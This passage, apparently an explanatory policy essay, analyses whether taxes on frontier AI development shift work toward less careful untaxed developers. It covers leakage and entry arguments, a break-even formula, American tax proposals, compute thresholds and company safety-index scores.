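# Whether AI risk taxes shift frontier work toward less cautious developers

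## What an AI risk tax is and how it could change who builds frontier AI

An AI risk tax is a charge on developing or using artificial intelligence, meant to make developers bear the expected harm they impose on others. Economists call this kind of charge a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in 1920. An AI risk tax usually targets frontier work, the research and training that produces models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The tax changes how much frontier work is done, and it can also change who does it, because some developers will owe the tax (covered developers) and others will not (uncovered developers). An uncovered developer might be a start-up too small to owe anything, a laboratory in another country, or a project that releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

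### External costs and corrective taxes

An external cost falls on people outside an activity, who receive no compensation for it. In Pigou's example of factory smoke, the owner pays for coal and labour but not for the soot that neighbours put up with, so the goods are priced too low and the factory makes too many of them. A tax equal to the harm from one more unit of output makes the owner pay for that harm and decide whether the unit is still worth making.

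Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to AI and count catastrophic risk among its external costs. A developer keeps the gains from a more capable model, while everyone, including later generations, bears the risk that people lose control of it or use it to build biological weapons. Suppose a training run has a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10 trillion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm, and therefore the corrective tax, is $10 million. A developer who expects a $50 million profit before the tax would pay it and go ahead, while one who expects $5 million would drop the run, which is the right result because the expected harm exceeds the profit. In practice, nobody knows the probability needed to set the tax, and Faivre and Cen describe both the probability and size of such harm as inherently speculative.

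Proposals have tended instead to set the tax by how much it would deter developers. In 2023 Sammet and Wale proposed a tax on training that grows with the amount of data and the number of parameters and exempts developers below a threshold. In their worked example, the tax on a model the size of ChatGPT would be $1 billion, which is about 200 times the cost of training it and isn't based on an estimate of harm. The tax on a small model that detects skin cancer would be very low.

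Most other AI taxes have a different purpose. Faivre and Cen distinguish taxes that correct harmful activity from taxes that redistribute AI's gains and taxes that pay for public oversight. The purpose determines what a government should tax and how heavily. A corrective tax has to fall on something the developer can still reduce, at a rate close to the harm from one more unit of it. A tax for sharing gains can fall on profits or wealth. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, fits with the taxes for sharing gains. After a company hands over the shares, its next training run costs the same as it would have before.

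Faivre and Cen argue that when a tax leads people to switch to a substitute, the corrective case for the tax holds only if the switch reduces net harm rather than just moving the harm outside the tax base. Much of the dispute over AI risk taxes is about whether this condition holds.

### The leakage argument and the entry argument

Critics of a risk tax say that it will fall on careful firms while careless ones escape it. The firms easiest to tax are large, visible and law-abiding, and they may also be the ones that spend most on safety. Money that goes to the tax cannot go to computing power or safety research, so taxed firms slow down or raise prices, and customers and investors move to firms that do not pay. The underlying worry appears in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which holds that very capable AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety,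 so developers willing to drop safety may get there first, and that regulation is hard to apply beyond national borders.

The AI company Anthropic makes a version of this leakage argument about its own conduct. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concludes that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A tax would slow a developer rather than stop it, and Anthropic would presumably have to pay it, but the mechanism is the same. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, Zvi Mowshowitz applied the argument to a proposed tax on each call to a language model. He wrote that without monitoring of computers worldwide, such a tax means "handing the future to whoever is most willing and able to dodge taxes". He objected more to the tax base than to the idea of a tax, and preferred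 to tax training runs, which are easier to find.

Supporters of a risk tax reply that it keeps out the most worrying developers. A start-up with little funding could not pay for the damage if its model did great harm, so the threat of a lawsuit hardly restrains it. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that the race between developers makes this problem worse, because a firm that alone diverts resources to safety risks falling behind faster rivals. Even a judgment-proof firm would have to pay a tax due before training, and the tax would be hardest on developers that could barely afford to train a model in the first place.

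Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, give this entry argument a mathematical form. Their model is a contest, a race in which each team's chance of a fixed prize depends on its effort relative to its rivals'. A team that invests *x* wins with probability

$$p = a\,\frac{x}{b + x + x_{\text{rivals}}}$$

where *a* is the best chance the team could ever have and *b* measures how hard the research is for it. With a cost of *c* per unit of effort, the team invests only if *a/c* − *b* exceeds what its rivals invest. A tax at rate *t* on the prize shrinks the first term to (1 − *t*)*a/c*, and the team gives up altogether once *t* reaches 1 − *bc/a*. Take two teams that both have *b* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, a strong one with *a* = 0.8 and a weak one with *a* = 0.4. The weak team gives up at a tax of 50% and the strong one at 75%, so any rate in between removes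 only the weak team.

This supports the entry argument less firmly than it might seem. In the basic version of the model, the weaker team stays out even with no tax, because only the most competitive team invests. The weaker team enters only under some conditions, such as when the leader pursues profit instead of the best chance of winning and so invests less. Naudé and Dimitri also apply the tax to every team, at a rate that rises with how unsafe the winner's system is. The model therefore leaves out developers who can avoid the tax, and these are the ones critics worry about.

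The entry argument also assumes that marginal entrants are less careful or make other developers less careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in a model that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety towards speed and raises the risk of disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who were behind in a simulated race were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Neither result is specifically about poorly funded AI companies.

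Advocates of the entry and leakage arguments disagree less than they suggest. Both see careless developers as the problem, but they differ on whether those developers would owe the tax. The entry argument applies if a reckless start-up trains above the threshold in a country with the tax, and the leakage argument applies if it trains just below the threshold or in a country without the tax.

### Adding up the risk

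One sum can hold both arguments. Give each developer *i* an amount of frontier work *w* and a hazard *h*, the expected harm to others from one unit of that work. Total risk is then

$$R = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

A tax can change this total by changing how much work is done worldwide (the scale effect), shifting work between more and less careful developers (the selection effect), or making each developer more or less careful (the effort effect).

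In an invented example of how these combine, covered developers do 80 units of work at a hazard of 1, and uncovered developers do 20 units at a hazard of 3. Total risk is 80 + 60 = 140, an average of 1.4 per unit. A tax leads covered developers to cut 10 units and uncovered developers to add 5. The scale effect, which is the net loss of 5 units at the old average hazard, lowers risk by 7. The selection effect raises risk by 12, because the uncovered share of the work grows from 20% to about 26%. Total risk therefore rises to 145, even though there is less frontier work.

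Now suppose the tax also makes covered developers slightly more careful, lowering their hazard from 1 to 0.9. This cuts the risk from their remaining 70 units by 7 and brings total risk down to 138. That is below its level before the tax, so this small change is enough to make the tax reduce risk instead of increasing it.

### The break-even rule

Leave effort aside for the moment. Let the hazard ratio *k* be the hazard of an uncovered developer's work divided by the hazard of a covered developer's work, and let the leakage rate *L* be the rise in uncovered work for each unit that covered developers cut. When covered developers cut one unit, risk falls by *h*. Uncovered developers then add *L* units, each with a hazard of *kh*. The net change is

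$$\Delta R = -h + L \cdot kh = h\,(Lk - 1)$$

so total risk rises exactly when *L* times *k* is greater than 1. The break-even leakage rate is 1/*k*. In the table, the last two columns give the change in risk for each unit of covered work cut, measured against the hazard of that unit.

| Hazard ratio *k* | Break-even leakage | Change in risk if *L* = 20% | Change in risk if *L* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
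| 1.5 | 67% | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 33% | −0.40 | +0.50 |
| 10 | 10% | +1.00 | +4.00 |

If uncovered developers are 1.5 times as dangerous as the firms that pay the tax, the tax raises risk once they replace more than two thirds of the work those firms give up. If they are ten times as dangerous, replacing more than a tenth is enough. If they are no more dangerous, the tax raises risk only if they add more work than the taxed firms give up.

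The rule comes from the economics of pollution, where governments often regulate some plants and not others. Fowlie (2007), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, modelled a fixed number of firms that sell the same good and each choose how much to produce, and showed that taxing only the cleaner ones can raise total emissions. When the taxed firms are identical, the model gives a leakage rate of *N*/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the number of untaxed rivals. The rate is one half with one untaxed rival, two thirds with two, and nine tenths with nine. With one untaxed rival, the tax therefore backfires if the hazard ratio is above 2. That threshold is worryingly low, but it depends on buyers treating the rivals' goods as interchangeable and on the rivals having room to expand, and both conditions may not hold for an untaxed AI developer.

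Backfiring is not the norm even in electricity, where the goods really are interchangeable. Fowlie simulated a Californian carbon market that exempted power plants in other states. Higher emissions from the exempt plants offset 62% to 65% of the regulated plants' cuts. These percentages measure emissions rather than output, so they correspond to *L* times *k*, which is below 1. Total emissions fell by about 3%, compared with 9% to 10% when the rules covered every plant.

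The relevant hazards are those of the work that disappears and the work that replaces it, which may differ from the average for either group. The entry argument matters here because some of the lost work may come from careless newcomers. Suppose the tax covers careful leaders with a hazard of 1 and a careless newcomer with a hazard of 4, and each accounts for half of the cut. The lost work then has an average hazard of 2.5. If the uncovered replacement has a hazard of 3, the effective ratio is only 1.2, and the break-even leakage rate is 83%, compared with 33% if only the careful leaders had cut work.

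### Where the rule stops working

The rule holds each developer's hazard fixed, but an AI developer chooses how careful to be. The assumption is reasonable for a power plant, whose emissions per unit of electricity barely change in the short run. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, giving each firm more resources always brings the decisive system sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. With few firms in the race, better-resourced ones can be safer, so a tax that reduces their resources could make them less careful. "The answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources," Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Eyal and Arbel's *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025) targets hazard directly, with credits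 for safety research and for buying safe AI, and escalating penalties for firms that do not comply.

Adding up units of work can also misdescribe the harm. James Lester raised this in a comment on Sammet and Wale's proposal. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, but the first company to train a new generation of model does much more harm, by pushing the frontier forward, than companies that later train something similar. If Lester is right, extra work by an uncovered developer who stays well behind adds little risk, whatever its habits, and the same work adds a great deal once that developer takes the lead. *k* would then jump at the moment of overtaking. (Chances of a single catastrophe do not strictly add up either: two developers who each run a 10% chance produce 19% between them and not 20%. For small chances the difference is negligible.)

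Finally, the rule assumes a fixed set of developers, but a tax may drive some out, and others may enter if the leaders slow down. Long-run studies of other industries suggest caution. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2012) found that making domestic cement producers pay the full external cost of their carbon left society worse off, because dominant firms already produced too little and foreign rivals replaced only part of the lost output. This measure counts lost cement as well as pollution, so the result does not mean that emissions rose.

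Whether a particular tax raises or lowers risk depends on who owes it, how much of the lost work is replaced, and how hazardous the replacement work is compared with the original. It also depends on which developers enter or leave, how much each changes its safety effort in response, and how long a lead the taxed developers could lose.

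## Which developers pay, and how others stay below the threshold

Two choices in a tax law decide which developers owe the tax. One is the tax base, the thing the government charges for, such as sales or electricity. The other is the threshold, the level of revenue, spending or training compute below which a developer owes nothing. (Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model.)

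American lawmakers proposed many AI taxes in 2026, but few of them are risk taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options into taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI products and automation, plus general reforms such as a wealth tax. None of the 34 is a charge on training compute. The reasons Ramzanali gives include raising money, discouraging layoffs, checking corporate power and making data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours.

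The proposals still matter because a risk tax would probably use their bases and definitions, and any tax can shift work between developers, whatever its purpose. Each base affects five kinds of developer differently: a large laboratory that sells access to its models, a start-up below the threshold, a publisher of open weights, a foreign laboratory, and a firm that trains models for its own use in its own data centres.

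### Tokens and AI revenue

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August, would tax tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write and that AI companies bill for. A company would pay a percentage of the value of its tokens or a percentage of its AI revenue, whichever is larger. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, gives the starting rates as 2% and 3%, respectively, and reports that they would rise once unemployment exceeds 5%.

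In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that without the double test, companies could lower their tax bills by redefining a token. The worry is reasonable because each company defines its own tokens, so the same prompt can produce different counts on ChatGPT and Claude (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, 2026).

At those rates, most sellers would be taxed on their revenue. A company that sells $10 billion of tokens at market price owes $200 million under the token test and $300 million under the revenue test, so it pays $300 million. The token test sets the tax only when a company's tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, which could happen if it gives many of them away.

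The tax would fall on a large laboratory that sells access. According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026), it covers both developers of foundation models (general-purpose models that others can build on) and those who sell access to them. PRIA's bill-tracking summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, mentions only large models and adds that the tax covers sales between related companies but excludes some research and non-profit uses. A start-up with a small model may therefore owe nothing, and one with a large model but few sales would owe little.

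A publisher of open weights sells no tokens when others download and run its model. The bill shifts the tax to the company that deploys the model, but only if that company uses it to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A hobbyist who runs the model at home would owe nothing, and presumably neither would a company that uses it to do more work with the same staff. Customers who dislike the taxed price could switch to open-weight models.

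The tax also doesn't apply to training, so a developer could spend $5 billion on a training run and owe nothing until it sold something. A firm that kept the model for its own staff might never owe anything, though this is unclear because PRIA describes the tax base as tokens processed, while Casar's office describes it as tokens sold. Foreign laboratories are a more practical problem. A tax at the point of sale can cover their American sales, much as a sales tax covers imported goods, but it's hard to collect from a company with no American office.

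The bill's tax is designed to correct only for effects on jobs. Casar wants it to offset a tax break for firms that automate work, and the bill ties the rate to unemployment. Two companies with equal sales would owe the same tax even if one had spent months testing its model for dangerous abilities and the other had done no testing.

Senator Mark Kelly's plan for an AI fund does not specify what would be taxed. The Tax Foundation lists taxes on the industry's revenue or profits among the options. The difference is currently large because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profits and so pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali notes.

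### Company stock

Senator Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI business. Each would issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of its stock. AI business includes data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics, and the development, distribution or sale of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) objects that this definition covers Tesla, Waymo, Nvidia and Dell as well as the AI laboratories.

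Besides the one-time charge it is known for, the bill requires a covered company to issue an equal number of shares to the fund whenever it later issues shares to investors or employees. A laboratory that sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for a training run would also have to give the government shares worth $10 billion. Borrowing the money would avoid this. So would using profits from another business, but the bill also orders companies to separate their AI business from the rest of the company, so Google could no longer fund AI research from its advertising income.

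Sanders's main purpose is to share the gains from AI, but the tax could also affect risk because the fund's managers would vote its shares and choose directors, who could lawfully put public safety ahead of profit. The managers would have to pursue five goals: public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, by the academics who proposed the idea, calls the legislation an important step in mitigating AI's risks.

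A laboratory could do frontier work for years without owing anything under this bill. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion before it had a product to sell. A publisher of open weights would also owe nothing unless its AI business brought in $200 million some other way. It is less clear whether a bank that trained models for its own use would owe the tax. The models themselves would bring in no receipts, but the definition covers any business "engaged in activities related to" AI data centres or services, which might include much of the bank.

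The definition has no exception for foreign companies, so on paper a large Chinese laboratory would owe half its stock, but the US Treasury would probably struggle to collect it. The rules for American companies that move abroad are more realistic. One treats a relocated company as American if its old shareholders still own more than half of it, unless it does substantial business in its new country.

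### Electricity and data centres

The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), now in force, charges data centres with at least one megawatt of electrical capacity 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to July 2028. The tax also covers power that a data centre generates for itself. Uptime Institute (2026), which advises data-centre operators, estimates that a 100-megawatt site would owe about $8.7 million a year.

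The Virginia tax on electricity is small compared with the cost of frontier training. A run of 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost about $140 million. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the run would use about 97 million kilowatt-hours. The tax on that electricity would be about $1.1 million, or less than 1% of the rent.

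Virginia also refunds whatever it collects above $600 million a year, in proportion to what each operator paid. Data centres would reach that cap at an average load of about 6.2 gigawatts. At 8 gigawatts they would pay $771 million and get $171 million back, which lowers the effective rate to 0.86 cents. Above the cap, the industry as a whole pays no additional tax for using more electricity, whereas a corrective tax would keep charging for each additional unit of harm. Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption* infers from the cap that the state wanted to balance its budget and not to discourage data centres. The tax also applies to wind and solar power.

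An electricity tax covers developers that a sales tax misses, because a data centre uses power whether its owner plans to sell a model, give it away or keep it. A start-up that rents chips also pays if the data centre operator passes on the cost. But developers can avoid Virginia's tax by training in another state, and the tax falls on photo storage as heavily as on frontier training.

Developers could not avoid a federal tax by moving to another state. Leddy describes one such proposal in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The bill, from Representative Andrea Salinas, would charge data centres above one megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour and raise a projected $1.76 billion a year for uses such as housing and public lands. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed a low single-digit percentage tax on data-centre operators' gross receipts, partly to help workers who lose their jobs to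 AI.

For some developers, the exemptions in Wyden's proposed tax would matter more than the rate. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson report in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that small data centres and corporate IT departments would be exempt. A bank that trained its own models might count as a corporate IT department, although a separate minimum tax on large users of data centres could still apply to it. Lautz and colleagues also warn that a tax on American data centres could push investment abroad.

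### Chips

In January 2026 the White House imposed a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips but exempted those for use in American data centres. Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026) lists further exemptions for start-ups and for research and development. As a result, hardly any AI developer pays the duty. Hsiao's *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (2026) reports that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with no meaningful duty paid on them.

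The government could end the data-centre exemption. It was due to review it by 1 July but had published nothing by late August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, estimates in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) that taxing data centres' chips and servers would cost about $180 billion a year. That is 300 times the most Virginia can keep from its electricity tax.

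Governments can also charge for chip exports. The law firm Pillsbury describes a policy under which the United States allows sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to China in return for a 25% fee. This is the only one of these charges aimed mainly at foreign developers' costs, though Nvidia and AMD may absorb part of it. Chinese laboratories can avoid it by using Chinese chips. Neither the duty nor the fee is a risk tax, because neither depends on what the buyer does with the chips, but a government could collect a risk tax at the same point.

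### Training compute

The closest thing to a risk tax is a tax on training, which Sammet and Wale proposed and Zvi Mowshowitz preferred to a tax on use. A developer would owe it even if it sold nothing, so it would apply to open-weight publishers and to firms that train models for their own use. A laboratory that trained abroad would avoid the tax unless the government made payment a condition of selling in its market.

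The table sets out whom each base covers. The last row assumes a tax on training runs above some fixed amount of compute.

| Tax base | Large laboratory selling access | Start-up below the threshold | Open-weight publisher | Foreign laboratory | Firm training for its own use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens or AI revenue (Casar) | Yes | Little or nothing | No, though some users pay | On American sales, if collectable | Mostly no |
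| Company stock (Sanders) | Yes | No | Only with $200 million in AI receipts | On paper | Unclear |
| Electricity (Virginia) | For work in Virginia | Through its rent | For work in Virginia | For work in Virginia | For work in Virginia |
| Data-centre receipts (Wyden) | Yes | Through its rent | Through its rent | Only in American data centres | Perhaps exempt |
| Chip imports | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt in American data centres | No | Exempt in American data centres |
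| Chip exports to China | No | No | If Chinese | If Chinese | If Chinese |
| Training compute | Yes | No | Yes, above the cutoff | No, if it trains abroad | Yes, if officials find the run |

Taxes on sales miss developers who do not sell, and taxes on electricity or training miss those who work outside the country. Combining the two would close most of the gaps within a country, but it would still miss a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away, because that laboratory has no sales to tax and no operations in the country.

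### Cutoffs in existing AI law

No government has set a threshold for a risk tax, but several have decided which developers their AI safety laws cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

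A tax with the same compute and revenue tests would miss some frontier work. A well-funded laboratory could train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and owe nothing because it had no customers yet. Because the revenue test uses the previous year's figure, a company that grew from $100 million to $5 billion in a year would first owe tax the year after.

New York's original test would have covered such a laboratory. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It also covered some models made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) if the computing cost more than $5 million. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the state replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. The change spares start-ups,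 but it also bases the cutoff on a developer's later revenue instead of its spending on training.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute cutoff than the American laws and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can classify models below the cutoff as posing systemic risk based on other evidence. The rule applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, regardless of where the model was trained, and the Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk. A tax modeled on the European rule would cover foreign laboratories and open-weight models better than one modeled on the American laws, provided that the developer wants to do business in Europe.

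Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating companies instead of individual models. A law would apply to a company once its total spending on AI research and development passed some level, and would then cover all of its frontier work. A company could not escape a tax designed this way by dividing its work among several smaller models, and would owe it even if it trained models only for its own use. But a small company that cheaply copied a dangerous model would owe nothing, however capable the copy.

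### What it costs to cross a threshold

A threshold can be a notch, which means that a company that crosses it owes tax on its whole base, so the bill jumps. The alternative is a tax on the excess, which applies only to the part of the base above the threshold.

If a 5% tax starts at $500 million in revenue, a company with $501 million owes about $25 million when the tax applies to all its revenue (a notch), but $50,000 when it applies only to the excess over $500 million.

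If the company earns a 20% margin, it makes $100 million in profit just below the $500 million notch and about $75 million just above it. Its profit does not return to $100 million until its revenue reaches about $667 million, so at any revenue in between, it would have been better off staying at $500 million.

The general formula is short. Let *T* be the threshold, *t* the tax rate and *m* the margin on extra revenue. Growing from *T* to some larger revenue *R* earns the company *m*(*R* − *T*) and costs it *tR* in tax, so it breaks even at

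$$R^{*} = \frac{mT}{m - t}$$

| Margin on extra revenue | Company is worse off between $500 million and |
|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 million |
| 20% | $667 million |
| 50% | $556 million |

A company whose margin is no higher than the tax rate never breaks even. The formula uses the margin on additional sales, so it also applies to a laboratory that loses money overall because of its research costs. If such a laboratory earns 50 cents on each extra dollar of sales, it would want to avoid only a fairly narrow range.

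Fast growth further weakens the incentive to stay below the threshold. A company that doubles its revenue every year goes from $500 million to $667 million in about five months, and few founders would give up that growth to save $25 million. Staying below makes more sense for a slow-growing company, or for one that could do so on paper by delaying invoices or selling through a partner. Lawmakers have anticipated some of these tactics. California counts affiliates' revenue, and the U.S. Senate bill treats companies under common control as one.

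Sanders's $200 million threshold is also a notch, and a much steeper one. The existing owners lose half of their company when it crosses the threshold, so its value would have to double to make them as well off as before. The owners of a laboratory worth $4 billion with $190 million in AI receipts would have good reason to put off the next $10 million of sales. The laboratory could keep training models in the meantime, because the tax depends on receipts.

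### Evidence that firms stay below cutoffs

The best-known evidence comes from French employment law. At 50 employees, a French firm had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and follow stricter rules on mass layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more than twice as many with 49 employees as with 50. Economists call this clustering just below a threshold "bunching".

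The paper then uses a model in which managers differ in ability and better managers run larger firms. Without the rules, firm sizes should tail off smoothly, so the size of the pile-up and the shortage of firms above it indicate how costly the rules are. The estimated cost was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. The loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP in the main version, where wages adjust only partly, and 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Some of the pile-up may come from employers under-reporting their staff rather than staying small.

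A fairly modest cost was therefore enough to hold back many firms near the line. But not everyone responds to a notch. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) studied Pakistan's income tax, which raised the rate on a person's whole income at certain thresholds. They found clear bunching below those thresholds, but also many taxpayers just above them who would have kept more money by earning less.

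Nobody appears to have made a similar count of AI developers near 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, which would be difficult because there are few of them and many do not disclose their training compute. The nearest evidence is from chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on data transfer between chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the transfer speed cut to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, a similar version of the H100. A year later the government removed transfer speed from the test, so reducing it no longer exempted a chip.

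Nvidia's response suggests that AI companies will redesign a product to fit under a technical limit when enough money depends on it. A developer near a compute cutoff can stay below it by starting from someone else's open-weight model, distilling a stronger one, or shifting computation from training to answering questions. The French evidence is more relevant to revenue thresholds, where small and medium-sized laboratories are the ones likely to keep their revenue just below the line. The leaders earn billions of dollars and could not fall below $500 million without abandoning most of their business.

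### How a fixed compute cutoff erodes

A developer can also end up below a compute cutoff without trying, because better training methods reduce the compute a given ability requires. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) compared more than 200 results from language models published between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

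If compute needs halve every *d* months, then a model that took *C* operations falls to a cutoff of *T* operations after

$$\text{months} = d \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{C}{T}\right)$$

An ability that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today would therefore fall below California's cutoff of 10²⁶ in about 13 months, with a range of eight to 22 months.

Developers can now match the original GPT-4 on standard tests while staying below the European compute cutoff. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, twice the cutoff. In December 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that did better on those tests. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each one. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third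 of the cutoff. The compute needed to reach GPT-4's performance had therefore fallen about sixfold in 21 months, halving roughly every eight months.

The cost falls at the same pace even if chips get no cheaper. Three halvings in two years would bring the $140 million run down to about $17 million, which many more start-ups could afford. A threshold set in dollars of training spending would weaken in the same way, and faster if chips did get cheaper.

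How much the erosion matters depends on where the danger comes from. The leading laboratories keep using more compute, so frontier work stays above the cutoff, while models that match the frontier of a year or two earlier fall below it. If James Lester is right that most of the harm comes from pushing the frontier forward, little is lost when these older abilities escape the tax. But if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, a cheaper model with that ability is just as dangerous, and by then more developers can build one.

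Lawmakers can lower the cutoff as methods improve. Sanders's bill would have the Treasury adjust it every year to keep it equivalent to 10²⁵ operations at the time the bill became law. If the computation needed for the same performance halves every eight months, the cutoff would fall to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 4.4 × 10²³ after three. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, while the European Commission can change the EU's cutoff itself. The legal research group LawAI has argued that a capable body should regularly update which models a policy covers.

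But a falling cutoff soon covers very small projects. At the chip prices used above, a training run of 4.4 × 10²³ operations costs about $600,000, which a university department could afford. The $200 million test in Sanders's bill would exempt the department, but it would also exempt a careless start-up that trained an equally capable model for the same price.

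## Whether the untaxed developers are less careful

The leakage argument assumes adverse selection, meaning that the tax falls mostly on careful developers and misses careless ones. It is much stronger if the hazard ratio *k* is well above 1.

Comparisons of developers often mix up the safety policies a company publishes, the money and effort it puts into safety, and the harm its work is likely to cause. Only the expected harm per unit of work counts towards *k*. A company can publish an excellent policy that its managers ignore, and a company with a large safety team can still do the most dangerous work in the industry because it has the most capable models.

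### How nine companies score

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators such as tests for dangerous abilities, protection of whistleblowers and military use. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall scores and the grades in three of the areas.

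| Company | Country | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
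| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

An American risk tax would probably cover the five American companies and miss much of the work of the four foreign ones. The American company scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairings of an American company with a foreign one. The exceptions are xAI against Z.ai and xAI against Alibaba. This supports the leakage argument, provided that the index measures the right thing.

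Sorting the same scores by country, openness and size gives these averages:

| Group | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| American companies, which mostly keep their best models closed | 1.78 | 0.65 to 2.66 |
| Chinese companies | 0.74 | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| Companies known for open weights (the Chinese three and Mistral) | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.88 |
| Large companies (the American five and Alibaba) | 1.63 | 0.65 to 2.66 |
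| Smaller companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) | 0.56 | 0.33 to 0.88 |

Country and openness overlap so closely among these nine companies that it's unclear which factor matters. Size seems to matter less. Alibaba is one of China's largest companies, and Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, yet their scores are almost identical.

The American companies also differ a lot from each other. The split between American and foreign companies accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and nearly all of the rest is among the five American companies. The effect of a tax would therefore depend on which American company cut back. Moving work from Anthropic to DeepSeek looks bad on these scores, while moving it from xAI to Z.ai looks harmless or slightly good. A tax on training within Europe would have a different effect, because it would fall on Mistral, which has the lowest score.

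The index leaves out some of the developers that matter most to the argument. It includes no small start-ups, because the institute chose companies mainly for their highly capable models, and it omits Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that makes the Kimi models.

### Policies, practice and disclosure

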